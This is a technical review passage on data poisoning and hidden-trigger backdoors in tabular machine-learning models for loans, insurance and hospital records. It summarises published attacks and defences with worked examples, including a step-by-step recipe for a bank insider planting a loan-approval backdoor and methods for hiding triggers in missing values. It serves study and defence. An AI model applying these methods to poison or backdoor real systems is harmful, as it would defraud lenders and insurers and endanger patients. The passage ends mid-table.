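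Sun and colleagues also suggest that the scores could guide how often to repeat expensive tests. *Susceptible Temporal Patterns Discovery* (2021) applies a similar idea to patterns over time, aiming to guide how staff monitor patients. Such uses need caution because the scores describe the model, not the patient. Temperature came last or nearly last in both of Sun and colleagues' rankings, but a nurse still needs it to notice an infection.

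Attacks can also test a model's stability. *Sex-Stratified Machine Learning for the Prediction of Post-COVID Condition*, a study of 1,006 patients, used two gradient attacks to imitate errors in laboratory measurements. Real errors rarely all push a prediction the same way. If 20 values are each equally likely to be slightly too high or too low, the chance that all 20 err in the direction that most misleads the model is about one in a million. A model that withstands such an attack should also withstand ordinary noise of the same size, but one that fails might still be stable in practice. Adding random errors of the size that the laboratory actually makes would test practical stability more directly.

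## How do inserted training rows change what a model predicts?

Training fits a model to its rows, so each false row shifts the fit towards itself. The size of the shift depends less on the size of the table than on how many similar genuine rows counteract it. A few false rows can therefore reverse a prediction about an unusual borrower, but damaging a model's predictions overall usually requires false rows amounting to several per cent of the data. Most of the experiments below use linear models and random forests, so they provide less evidence about the boosted trees that many lenders use.

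### The attacker's problem

Poisoning consists of two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The attacker picks the rows, the bank fits a model to the clean and inserted rows together, and the attack succeeds or fails on that fitted model. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, set this out for linear models. In slightly adapted notation:

- D is the set of n clean training rows.
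- P is the set of p rows that the attacker inserts, so the poison rate is p/(n + p).
- θ stands for everything the model learns, such as the slope and intercept of a line.
- L(D ∪ P, θ) is the training loss, which measures how badly θ fits all the rows together. The bank picks the θ with the smallest loss, called θ*.
- V is a set of clean rows on which the attacker measures the result, and W(V, θ*) is the damage done there.

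The attacker's problem is then:

choose P to maximise W(V, θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ P, θ)

Take five clean rows, (1,1), (2,2) and so on up to (5,5), where the first number is a column and the second is the outcome. The best straight line through them has a slope of 1 and no error. Suppose the attacker may insert one row with an outcome of 0, and wants the line to fit the five clean rows as badly as possible. Testing each candidate means fitting a new line:

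| Inserted row | Slope of the new line | Mean squared error on the clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| (5, 0) | 0.375 | 1.17 |
| (7, 0) | 0 | 2.25 |
| (10, 0) | −0.15 | 2.74 |

With one column and one inserted row, anyone can search the options by hand. Real attacks involve dozens of columns and many rows, and the rows interact because each one changes the fitted model that the next one acts on. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) count about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels to flip in a table of 1,000 rows, and testing each choice would require training a separate model. Picking the most damaging flip, retraining and repeating takes far less computation, but 500 flips in a table of 5,000 rows can still require training 2.5 million trees.

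In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features*, Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues (2025) used a commercial solver to search for the best attack. It found one only for a toy version of the problem, with one inserted row and at most two numerical and two categorical columns.

Jagielski and colleagues look for a good attack rather than the best one. They copy some real rows, move each outcome to the opposite end of its range, and then shift the rows one at a time in whichever direction does more damage, refitting the model after each move. For linear models, they can calculate that direction exactly. The gradient of the training loss is zero at the fitted parameters θ*. It must still be zero after an inserted row moves slightly and the model is refitted, so they can calculate how θ* changes.

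A search for damaging training rows can easily get stuck on a weak attack. In one test on house prices, two searches started from the same rows and differed only in the data used to measure damage. The model's error reached 0.052 with one search and 0.369 with the other. A poisoning experiment may therefore show little damage only because the search was poor.

### Where a few rows matter

In the table of five points, the row at (3, 0) lowers the whole line by half a point without tilting it, because 3 is the average of the column. The row at (10, 0) has the same false outcome, but it tilts the line because 10 is far from the average. In a linear model, the further a row's value is from the average, the more the row can tilt the line.

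More clean data weakens the effect of an inserted row, but an extreme enough row can still flatten the slope. With 100 copies of each clean row, inserting (10, 0) lowers the slope only from 1 to 0.93, while inserting (100, 0) lowers it to 0.07, although it is one row out of 501. A check on the permitted range would stop (100, 0) but not (5, 0), which lies inside the range of the genuine data and still removes more than half of the slope in the small table.

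Logistic regression has some protection against false labels. During training, each row shifts a weight in proportion to the gap between the row's label and the predicted probability, multiplied by the row's value in that weight's column. The gap can't exceed 1, which limits the effect of a false label, but a row can still shift the weight a lot if the bank's checks allow large values in that column.

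Extreme values have no such effect in a tree, which sends an income of 50 million down the same branch as any other income above the highest cutoff. An inserted row's effect depends on how many rows share its leaf. If a leaf contains three defaults and one repaid loan, the tree predicts a default rate of 75%. If an attacker then inserts four repaid loans with similar column values, the rate falls to 3/8, or 37.5%. Those four rows would be 0.04% of a table of 10,000 loans.

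The four loans could even be real loans that accomplices take out and repay. This would be a clean-label attack, and it would cost them little more than the interest.

Abtahi et al. claim that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share of the training data. In a decision tree, this is true if the dataset grows without adding genuine loans to the leaf the attacker targets. Even with a million more loans in other leaves, the attacker needs no more poisoned rows. If the number of genuine loans in the targeted leaf grows in proportion to the dataset, the attacker needs proportionally more. A larger dataset therefore protects ordinary borrowers better than unusual ones, because fewer of the added loans land in the same leaves as unusual borrowers.

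Rare outcomes create the same weakness. If 100 of 100,000 card transactions are fraudulent, an attacker who relabels 20 of them as legitimate changes 0.02% of all rows but 20% of the fraud examples.

### Why penalties and larger leaves help

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss. Ridge regression, for example, adds λ times the sum of the squared weights, where the bank chooses λ. If λ is 10 and the loss is the sum of squared errors, the slope fitted to the five clean points is 0.5, and inserting (10, 0) changes it to −0.12. The shift is 0.62, compared with 1.15 without the penalty. However, the penalty also makes the model wrong on clean data, where the true slope is 1.

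The ridge penalty is more useful when the attacker can insert only a few rows. Suppose the loan purpose "boat" appears only in k inserted rows, and their outcomes are all 1 higher than the rest of the model predicts. With the other weights held fixed, ridge regression gives "boat" a weight of k/(k + λ). If λ is 10, two rows produce a weight of 0.17, compared with 1 without the penalty, while 200 rows produce a weight of 0.95.

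A minimum leaf size has the same effect in a tree. If every leaf must contain at least 100 loans, the four risky ones end up in a larger leaf with, say, 30 defaults among 100 loans. Inserting four repaid loans lowers that leaf's predicted rate from 30% to 28.8%. But inserted rows count towards the minimum, so an attacker who adds enough of them can create a leaf that wouldn't otherwise exist. The minimum also prevents the tree from learning that the original four borrowers really were riskier.

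Choosing λ is hard because a bank tunes it on data that may already be poisoned. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues chose λ on clean data and found that it had a very strong effect on how well their attacks worked. They left attacks on the choice of λ to future research.

### Drug doses, loans and house prices

In 2018, Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on three public datasets. One covers 5,700 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely between people. Another covers Lending Club loans, and the third covers 1,460 house sales. The attack experiments used 1,400 records from each dataset, a third of them for training, so a poison rate of 20% means roughly 100 inserted rows.

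The table shows how much the attack at that rate changed the warfarin doses predicted by ridge regression and by LASSO, which penalises the absolute size of the weights.

| Share of patients | Dose changed by at least (ridge) | Dose changed by at least (LASSO) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a rise of 139% would take it to about 72 mg, which could cause dangerous bleeding. At a poison rate of 8%, the attack still changed the dose by at least 75% for half of the patients. Both models were regularised, so regularisation alone was not enough to prevent these changes.

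A clinic would easily notice an attack like this before treating anyone if it compared the new model's doses with those its patients already take. The result is therefore better evidence of how much damage is possible than of what a careful attacker would attempt.

The attack was less effective on the loan data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a straight line fits this data poorly, so inserted rows stand out less from the genuine ones. Their model also predicted the interest rate, not whether the borrower would default, so the experiment provides little evidence about loan approvals.

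The most damaging attack on LASSO with the loan data was crude. It draws random rows with the same averages and correlations as the training data, sets every value to its column's minimum or maximum, and gives each row whichever extreme outcome adds more error. It did 11% more damage than the careful search and took about a hundredth of a second, compared with 160 seconds. The attacker needs only rough statistics about the data and the ability to query the model.

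Keeping the training data secret would not have helped much either. When the researchers designed the careful attack using a different sample of loans, it did 3% more damage to LASSO and 10% more to ridge than the version designed using the actual training data.

In 2025, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues attacked ridge regression on the house and healthcare data from the same public collection, with 300 training rows. Earlier attacks either treated categories as numbers and rounded them afterwards, or left them unchanged. Their attack gives every inserted row exactly one category per column. It alternates between adjusting the numbers and switching each row's categories to those that push the model's prediction for that row furthest from the row's false outcome.

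| Dataset | Error at 4% poison | Error at 20% poison | Gain over the earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.0125 | 0.0304 | 4.0–6.0% |
| Healthcare | 0.0042 | 0.0257 | 1.2–3.6% |

These are mean squared errors on unseen data, with outcomes scaled from 0 to 1. In square-root terms, the typical error on the healthcare data grew from about 6.5% of the outcome range to 16%. The attacker's gain from choosing categories well was small when the researchers tuned the penalty λ, but on house prices it grew to between 11% and 31% when they set λ to 0.1. A well-chosen penalty seems to remove much of a clever attack's advantage over a simple one, without stopping either.

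Neither study required its inserted rows to obey rules between columns, such as the instalment formula for loans. Enforcing such rules greatly changed the measured success of evasion, and it could well matter here too. An inserted loan that combines the largest amount with the smallest instalment would have high leverage, but a simple check would reject it.

Jagielski and colleagues cite *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, by Mozaffari-Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues, as a demonstration of medical data poisoning that predates their own.

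### Flipping labels in a forest

Random forests look resistant to label flipping when the attacker chooses which labels to flip at random. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) flipped 20% of the labels on 8,000 training images from each of two datasets, handwritten digits and clothing. Logistic regression lost 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on the digits and 5.0 on the clothing, while a forest of 100 trees lost 0.8 and 0.2.

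This offers a lender little reassurance, because the images fall into ten classes. Flipping 20% of the labels at random spreads them across nine wrong classes, so in a typical leaf the correct class keeps about 80% of the labels and each wrong one gets about 2%. Loans have only two outcomes, and lenders care about the predicted default rate as well as the majority outcome. Suppose borrowers in one leaf default 10% of the time. If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the recorded rate becomes 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. The majority outcome is still "repaid", but a bank that rejects applicants with a predicted default rate above 20% now refuses everyone in the leaf.

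Label flips chosen by an attacker do much more damage than random ones. Calzavara and colleagues built Timber, an attack that tries each possible flip, retrains the model, keeps the flip that lowers accuracy the most, and repeats. It assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the training data and the model's settings. A single flip rarely changes the test at the top of a decision tree, which depends on every row, but can easily change a test further down, which depends on fewer rows. To save time, Timber therefore works out in advance which flips could change which tests, and retrains only the affected branch.

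The next table shows the results after flipping 10% of the training labels. F1 combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and a perfect model scores 1. The faster version of the attack accepts the first flip that harms the model at all.

| Dataset | Clean F1 | After Timber | After the faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
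| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

Random label flips had so little effect compared with deliberate ones that Calzavara and colleagues left them out of their results. A forest that withstands careless labelling may therefore still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack.

The 10% figure also understates the attack. Timber flipped only positive labels, and only about 15% of the rows in Musk2 describe musks. If those are the positive class, flipping 10% of all rows relabels about two-thirds of them, and it would be surprising if the model still predicted well. The forests were also small, with at most 15 trees, and none of the datasets concerns credit.

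Timber doesn't extend easily to gradient-boosted trees. Trees in a forest are trained independently, so Timber can retrain one branch without changing the other trees. In a boosted model, each tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so one flipped label can change every tree that follows. Calzavara and colleagues leave the extension to boosting for future work. Boosted models might also be more vulnerable to false labels, since later trees concentrate on rows that the model still gets wrong, and these often include the mislabeled rows.

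Neural networks can memorise false labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which deep models perfectly fitted training data whose labels were all random, then failed on new data. A low training error is therefore not evidence that the labels are right.

### Everyone, one group, or the gap between groups

The experiments on regression and forests all measured damage over a whole test set. An attacker with a narrower aim keeps the same two-level problem but changes V and W, for instance by making V a single record. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that one wrongly labelled row flipped most of the predictions it targeted, while AUC on the other records changed by at most 0.001.

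If the attacker wants to harm or favour one subgroup, V contains only that group. For example, a broker's clients might all be self-employed people in one region. The bank has 200 past loans to this group, 60 of which defaulted, so a simple model predicts a 30% default rate and refuses them all at a threshold of 20%. The broker would have to insert 101 repaid loans into the training data to bring the predicted rate below 20%. If the bank had twice as many past loans to the group, with the same default rate, the broker would need 201.

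Editing recorded outcomes takes far fewer changes than inserting rows. Changing 21 of the 60 defaults to "repaid" brings the default rate to 19.5%, because each edit removes a default instead of diluting it. One employee with access to the outcome column can make those 21 edits and have about the same effect as adding 101 repaid loans.

In an attack on fairness, W might be the gap between two groups' approval rates. For example, a bank might have records of 10,000 past loans, 9,800 to group A and 200 to group B, with a true default rate of 15% in both. If the bank refuses applicants only when their group's recorded default rate is above 20%, it approves everyone and the gap is zero. Inserting 13 false defaults for group B raises its recorded rate to 43/213, or 20.2%, so the bank refuses the whole group. Getting group A refused would take 613 false defaults.

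| | Accuracy on clean loans | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 13 false defaults in group B | 83.6% | 100% | 0% |
| Both groups poisoned | 15.0% | 0% | 0% |

General damage is by far the greatest in the last row, but the gap in approvals is still zero. In the middle row, accuracy drops by only 1.4 points, which a bank could easily attribute to a change in the economy. Deleting the group column wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a postcode or job title can identify much the same people.

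This arithmetic shows that an attacker needs few rows to target a small group, but not how often such an attack would work on a real credit model with dozens of columns. Borrowers outside the group share most of its characteristics, and their rows would counteract the inserted ones.

The subgroup harms that Abtahi and colleagues describe in medicine are also hypothetical. In one scenario, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million, and a radiology model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. Nobody investigates for years, because the errors resemble existing inequalities in health care. In another, an insider alters past organ-allocation records so that a model favours particular centres or groups. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that the bias could take three to five years to notice, partly because few patients receive transplants and the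 outcomes take so long to appear. They have low confidence in this scenario, but small groups do make poisoning harder to detect. A hospital that checks its model separately for each group may have only a few dozen patients in the smallest one, too few to easily distinguish poisoning from chance.

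## How do inserted rows plant a hidden trigger?

A poisoned row has the most influence where few genuine rows resemble it, so an attacker planting a backdoor picks a combination of values that no genuine row has as the trigger. Nothing in the training data then contradicts the false pattern. In many experiments on tables, backdoors worked almost every time with 1% of the rows poisoned or less, while accuracy on ordinary records barely changed. But the number of rows needed varies widely. One inserted row was enough to halve a predicted health-insurance claim, while 1,000 rows were not enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a model that detects car-insurance fraud.

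### A backdoor in four steps

Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans and refuses any applicant whose predicted chance of default is above 20%. A dishonest employee could plant a backdoor like this:

1. Choose a trigger. The employee picks a loan for a boat, over 60 months, to someone with four dependants. If 1.5% of loans are for boats, 30% run for 60 months and 2% of borrowers have four dependants, and the three are unrelated, fewer than one loan in the table should have all three (10,000 × 0.015 × 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.9). The employee checks that none does.
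2. Insert rows. The employee adds 40 invented loans with the trigger and the label "repaid". Their other columns describe risky borrowers, with low incomes and large loans. If the borrowers looked safe, the model would predict repayment anyway and would have no reason to learn the trigger.
3. Let the bank train. The employee doesn't touch the software or the model.
4. Present the trigger. An accomplice with a low income applies for a large 60-month boat loan and claims four dependants.

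Here is what a decision tree might learn about borrowers with low incomes and large loans:

| Rows that share a leaf | Loans | Defaults | Predicted default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| After, if the tree doesn't separate the trigger | 240 | 80 | 33% |
| After, if it does: loans without the trigger | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| After, if it does: loans with the trigger | 40 | 0 | 0% |

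A tree with enough leaves will tend to separate the trigger, because doing so lowers the training error. The accomplice's score then drops from 40% to 0%, while every genuine borrower's score stays the same.

This is why ordinary test accuracy hardly changes. If the bank tests the model on 2,000 genuine loans and none has the trigger, the accuracy is exactly what it would have been without the attack. One genuine loan with the trigger could change it by at most 0.05 percentage points. The backdoor can even raise the measured accuracy. If the bank sets aside a random fifth of the poisoned table for testing, about 8 of the 40 invented loans end up in the test, and the model's predictions for them count as correct because they match the false labels.

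A broker without access to the database could get the same rows into the table by having accomplices take out such loans and repay them. The labels would then be correct, but the broker would have to guess which combination is missing from the bank's records.

### Where to put the trigger

Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) ran the first broad set of tests in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, using an attack known as Tabdoor. They attacked three neural networks that they class as transformers (TabNet, SAINT and FT-Transformer) and then XGBoost. One dataset contains 589,000 loans, and the others cover forest types, particle physics and astronomy. The attacker can see and change the training data but knows nothing about the model.

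The attack's basic trigger is a value that no genuine row can have, 10% beyond the column's range. If incomes in the table run from 0 to 150,000, the trigger is an income of 165,000. The attack overwrites that column in some existing rows and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. The success rate is the share of triggered test records that get that label.

At a poison rate of 3%, the choice of trigger column barely mattered, since even the worst one gave a success rate of about 100% in all but one case. At lower rates, an attacker who chose a bad column could need at least 20 times as many poisoned rows as one who chose a good column. Columns important for ordinary predictions made better triggers in the physics data and in an artificial dataset. On the loan data, though, less important columns often worked better than the most important ones for two of the networks.

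Columns with most values packed closely together also made better triggers than columns with evenly spread values, probably because developers usually convert numbers to standard deviations from the average before feeding them to a neural network. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, the standard deviation is about 29, and a trigger of 110 is about two standard deviations above the average. If they cluster around 50 with a standard deviation of 5, the same trigger is 12 standard deviations above the average.

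A range check can easily catch an out-of-range value, so Pleiter and colleagues also tried triggers made of ordinary values. They set the three most important columns to their most common values, after checking that no genuine row had all three values. They also tested a clean-label version, which adds an out-of-range trigger only to rows that already have the label the attacker wants.

| Trigger | Poison rate for a success rate of about 100% |
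|---|---|
| One to three columns, out of range | 0.5% or less in most cases |
| Three columns at their minimum values | 0.4% or less, with one exception |
| Three columns at their most common values | Up to 3% in most cases |
| One column out of range, clean labels | About twice the normal rate on the loan and physics data |

A trigger made of common values needs more poisoned rows because the model has to learn the combination. Each value alone appears in many genuine rows with both labels, so no single value can activate the backdoor.

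The clean-label rates are shares of the rows with the wanted label, not of the whole table. On the forest data, 2% meant 121 of the 6,075 rows with that label. The attack on TabNet needed those 121 rows for a result that took only 37 when the attacker could also change labels. In a clean-label attack, the other columns in a row already help to explain its label, so the model learns less about the trigger from each row. A broker's accomplices could partly avoid this problem, since they can look like bad risks and still repay.

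XGBoost was no safer than the neural networks. Most attacks on it reached 100% success at very low poison rates. Success rose more slowly for the out-of-range attack on the physics data, reaching 96% at a poison rate of 1%. The clean-label attack on the forest data was the weakest, at 83%. Trees are insensitive to extreme values, but this doesn't protect them from an out-of-range trigger. If the trigger is an income above 150,000 and no genuine income is that high, a single test at 150,000 separates all the poisoned rows from the genuine ones.

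Some of these successes may not be due to the backdoor. Pleiter and colleagues note that on the physics data, the three common values already made an unpoisoned model predict the attacker's target label in most cases, which is evasion and requires no poisoned rows. To measure what the poisoning adds, researchers would have to test the same trigger on a clean model and subtract its success rate there from its success rate on the poisoned model.

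### One trigger for numbers and categories

Tabdoor changes numerical columns, but many of the easiest things to lie about on a loan form are categories, which can't change by a small amount. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, deal with this by turning each category into a number based on how often it appears:

code = (count of the most common category − count of this category) / (count of the most common category − 1)

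The most common category gets 0, and one that appears only once gets 1. Where two categories tie, the method adds a small step to keep them apart. For example:

| Loan purpose | Loans | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 501 | 0 |
| Home repair | 301 | 0.40 |
| Boat | 101 | 0.80 |
| Wedding | 101 | 0.81 |

The trigger is a list of shifts, one for each column, that the attacker adds to a record. After each shift, the attack brings the number back into the column's range and rounds it to the nearest valid code. A shift of 0.38 in loan purpose would turn "car" into "home repair" and "home repair" into "boat". The same trigger produces different values in different records, so a search for one repeated value could miss it.

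To find the shifts, the attacker trains a model on the coded table and selects rows without the target label. Gradient descent adjusts the shifts until the model tends to predict the target label for those rows, with a penalty for moving values away from the most common ones. The attacker then applies the shifts to a random share of the training rows, changes their labels and converts the codes back into ordinary categories. The victim receives a normal-looking table and can prepare it however they like.

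XGBoost has no gradient to follow, so Tajalli and colleagues used it for their black-box test. They built the trigger on TabNet, poisoned the training data with it and trained XGBoost on that data. The next table shows success rates in per cent at a poison rate of 1%, the lowest they tested. Each cell gives two rates, one for each possible target label.

| Dataset | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
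|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (32,561 rows) | 96.9 / 98.5 | 91.0 / 92.4 | 97.4 / 82.6 | 99.1 / 98.5 |
| Bank marketing (11,162 rows) | 87.3 / 98.5 | 96.3 / 10.0 | 91.3 / 84.7 | 93.6 / 95.2 |
| Card fraud (284,807 rows) | 99.9 / 100.0 | 99.9 / 99.9 | 100.0 / 99.7 | 99.9 / 99.9 |

The 10.0 for SAINT is probably a misprint for 100.0, the rate at 2% poison. Nearly all the results on the forest and physics data were close to 100%, although SAINT reached only 95% on the physics data.

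The card-fraud results are the hardest to interpret, though they look the most impressive. About 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate. If the attack's target label is "legitimate" and the success rate counts every triggered transaction, a model with no backdoor that calls everything legitimate would also score 99.8%. If the target label is "fraud", poisoning 1% of the rows would create more than 2,000 false frauds in a dataset with about 500 real ones, and anyone who counted the labels would notice.

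CatBack's careful design helped against neural networks but not much against trees. At a 2% poison rate on the census data, Tabdoor's common-value trigger had a success rate of 2% to 19%, depending on the model, while CatBack's was 93% to 99.6%. But on XGBoost, a crude trigger made of random valid values succeeded 99.98% of the time, compared with 99.5% for CatBack, and it also did slightly better on the bank-marketing data. A lender that uses boosted trees therefore can't assume that planting a backdoor takes a sophisticated attacker.

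The attack still worked when the attacker had access to only 10% of the data. Success rates stayed above 99% on the three largest datasets but fell to 88–95% on the census data and 52–83% on the bank-marketing data. Tajalli and colleagues also uploaded poisoned tables to Google's AutoML, a commercial service that prepares data and trains models automatically. At a 2% poison rate, the backdoors succeeded 97–100% of the time, and the service gave no warning.

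Retraining does not reliably remove a hidden trigger. When the researchers shifted a quarter of the columns in part of the census data and retrained the models, the attack's success rate fell to 19% for TabNet but stayed at 99% for SAINT.

It is less clear that anyone could present this trigger in real life. The method keeps each column within its range and each category valid, but it has no rules linking columns, so a shifted loan amount might no longer match its instalment. The method also doesn't rule out shifting race or family relationship, both columns in the census data. Because the attacker designs the shifts to fool a clean TabNet, part of the success could again be plain evasion.

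### Why an insurer got two opposite results

Tabdoor and CatBack poison existing rows, which requires access to the stored data. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) instead added new rows, which is closer to what a broker or a local branch could do. Several of the researchers work for Debeka, a German insurer, but they used public datasets. They trained a neural network and a LightGBM model on each of two tasks: predicting the size of a person's health claims and detecting fraud in car claims.

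For the health data, the researchers designed three false customers with low recorded claims. One is a 20-year-old accountant in York with heart disease, and the disease, city and job form the trigger. Adding this row once to 11,123 training rows halved the predicted claim for the same customer. The models also learned to associate the trigger with low claims. For 20 other customers who shared the trigger but differed in most other ways, the median predicted claim dropped after only a few added rows. The overall error didn't noticeably change in any of the tests. An insurer that set premiums from these predictions would undercharge every customer who matched the trigger.

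On the car data, the attack mostly failed. The attacker wants the model to score a false claim below 0.5, so that it counts as honest. In most cases this took at least 200 identical copies of the claim, in a training set of 12,335. The most successful trigger included a make of car that appears only three times in the training data. Even with that trigger, it took 40 copies to change the neural network's decision on that exact claim, and more than 200 for the network to learn the pattern reliably. When the researchers varied the other columns to make the copies less obvious, two of the three triggers failed completely with 1,000 added rows. The third changed the neural network's predictions, but not reliably, and it didn't work on LightGBM.

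Kühlem and colleagues offer several explanations. The health data has only 12 input columns, and some of the influential ones contain rare values that make good triggers. The car data has about 30, so a trigger of a few columns has to outweigh more evidence. The health network also has 52,291 adjustable parameters, compared with 701 in the car network, which might help it memorise a single row. However, shrinking the health network to 2,641 parameters made no apparent difference to the attack.

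The tree models' settings are a more likely explanation for the results. The car-fraud model needed at least 170 rows in every leaf, compared with 27 in the health model, so a smaller group of inserted rows couldn't form a leaf by itself. When the researchers lowered this minimum to 20 and made the trees larger in other ways, the car-fraud model became far easier to attack.

The researchers also suggest that their focus on catching as many frauds as possible made the car models harder to fool. In training, the neural network counted each fraud 16 times. Suppose 20 frauds and 200 honest claims resemble the attacker's claim. The weighted share of fraud is 320/520, or 62%, and the attacker must insert 121 fake claims labeled honest to bring it below 50%. Without the weights, the share would be 9%, and the model would accept the claim without any attack. This protection comes with many false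 alarms. The LightGBM model flagged 727 of the 1,542 test claims, and only 88 of those were fraudulent. The weighting would also help an attacker who wanted the model to flag honest claims, since each inserted fraud would count 16 times.

The type of prediction probably matters too. A model that predicts an amount in euros can be wrong by tens of thousands, and if it is trained with squared error, a row's influence on the model grows with the size of the error. A single false label has only limited influence on a yes-or-no model.

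The backdoor would be awkward to use even on the health data, because customers have to match the trigger and an insurer can easily check where someone lives. A broker would therefore need to choose a trigger that fits a real group of clients, or plant several. The researchers also removed duplicate rows before training, which would have deleted most of the attacker's identical copies if they had been added before that step.

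### Hiding a trigger in hospital measurements

Hospital records make it harder to design a believable trigger because each measurement changes differently over time. A patient's blood pressure changes from hour to hour, for example, but their height doesn't. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) built a trigger that follows these patterns. They used 21,139 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, each with 17 measurements over 48 hours, and attacked three models that predict death in hospital.

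For each measurement, the attack calculates how values at different hours vary together. It then draws a random series of 48 small changes with the same pattern, so the changes to height stay almost constant and the changes to blood pressure rise and fall. It adds these changes only where staff took a measurement.

The trigger's size was limited using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a change relative to how much the values normally vary and how they move together. The cap was 2 for each measurement, while a random 48-value series has an average distance of about 6.9.

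With 1% to 5% of the training records poisoned, the strongest version of the attack made the models mispredict 97% to 100% of patients whose records contained the trigger. AUC on patients without the trigger stayed about the same. The attack worked less well on the LSTM, which processes the hours in order, than on the two simpler models. Joe and colleagues suspect the LSTM relies mostly on the last few hours, so changes earlier in the record have little effect.

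The trigger's values are realistic for each measurement alone, but the relationships between measurements may not be. Because the method draws the 17 series independently, it could raise systolic blood pressure while lowering diastolic pressure, or change one blood value without changing another that depends on it. A check that compares related measurements might detect this.

Presenting the trigger also takes many changes. A record has 17 × 48 = 816 entries, and about 57% are missing, so the attacker would have to change the remaining 350 or so. In Sun and colleagues' evasion attack, changing about 27 values was often enough. With a backdoor, however, the attacker can add the same changes to any patient's record without running a new search or using the model.

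### When the trigger is a gap

A year later, Joe and colleagues found a simpler trigger in the missing values of patient records. Before training, hospital software usually fills each gap with the last measured value, or with a standard value if there was no earlier measurement. It often also makes a mask, a second table that contains 1 where staff took a measurement and 0 where the software filled a gap. Many models take the mask as extra input columns because it improves their predictions.

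The trigger in this attack is one particular mask. To match it, the attacker deletes some measurements and fills some gaps with the value that the software would have put there anyway:

| | 06:00 | 07:00 | 08:00 | 09:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate in the record | 112 | 115 | – | 118 |
| Original mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Trigger mask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Heart rate after the attack | 112 | – | 112 | 118 |

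In this invented example, the attacker deletes the 07:00 reading and adds one at 08:00. After the software fills the new gap, the model receives 112 instead of 115 at both times. This barely changes the values, but it makes the mask match the trigger.

With 0.4% of the training data poisoned, this trigger succeeded 98% of the time against a simple regression model, while the 2021 method needed 3% for the same result. The researchers think the mask is easier to learn because it is identical in every poisoned record. The 2021 trigger appears only where a patient has measurements, so each poisoned record contains a different part of it.

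Joe and colleagues attacked four models in both directions, making survivors look likely to die and dying patients look safe. At a 2% poison rate, all four models ranked triggered patients less accurately than chance. Their performance on ordinary patients barely changed, with PR-AUC falling by about 0.01 on average. Raising the rate to 5% visibly hurt that performance when the aim was to make dying patients look safe. Only 13.5% of the training patients died, so relabelling 5% of all records as survivors removes more than a third of the deaths in the training data.

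They also restricted the backdoor to patients who weighed more than 80 kg. When they poisoned only the heavier patients' records, the models reacted to the mask in everybody. The researchers therefore added the mask to some lighter patients' records too but kept the correct labels. This taught the models to react to the mask mainly in heavier patients, although the restriction worked less well for some models than for others.

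Missing values hide a trigger well because they often occur for innocent reasons. Staff in an emergency don't have time to fill in every field, and doctors order blood tests at irregular times. A false potassium value can be out of range or contradict the next test, but a blank has no value that could do so. The hospital also can't check a blank against the true value unless it keeps a separate log from the laboratory or monitor.

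Real gaps follow patterns, though, so a random mask can look odd. The researchers trained a neural network on genuine masks to generate a realistic one. They measured how similar it was to genuine masks, which doesn't show whether a nurse would find the record strange. A mask covers two days of care, so someone with access to the database could produce it much more easily than someone at the bedside.

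The attack depends on the model learning from which values are missing. A developer can remove that signal by leaving out the mask, though this would probably reduce accuracy. Boosted trees may be exposed even without a mask, because packages such as LightGBM can accept missing values directly and learn which branch to send them down. A loan applicant could then present a trigger by leaving three optional fields blank, without stating anything false. Neither of the studies by Joe's group tested boosted trees or loan data, so this remains only a possibility.

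### Are 100 to 500 poisoned samples enough?

Abtahi and colleagues claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset. They base this on studies of language models, image models, and reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. None of these predicts from structured records, and the image results come mostly from everyday pictures, with only some medical images. The review's two scenarios closest to tabular data, on organ allocation and crisis triage, assume 300 to 1,000 altered records, and the researchers rate their confidence in both as low.

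Their explanation for why dataset size doesn't matter is also weak. They point out that training a model for three to five rounds uses 250 poisoned samples 750 to 1,250 times in total. But it also uses every clean sample three to five times, so in a dataset of a million, the ratio of poisoned to clean samples stays at about 1 to 4,000 however many rounds the training lasts.

The experiments on tables don't support a fixed range:

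| Attack | Model | Poisoned rows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kühlem and colleagues, health claims | LightGBM and neural network | 1 | Halved the prediction for the same customer |
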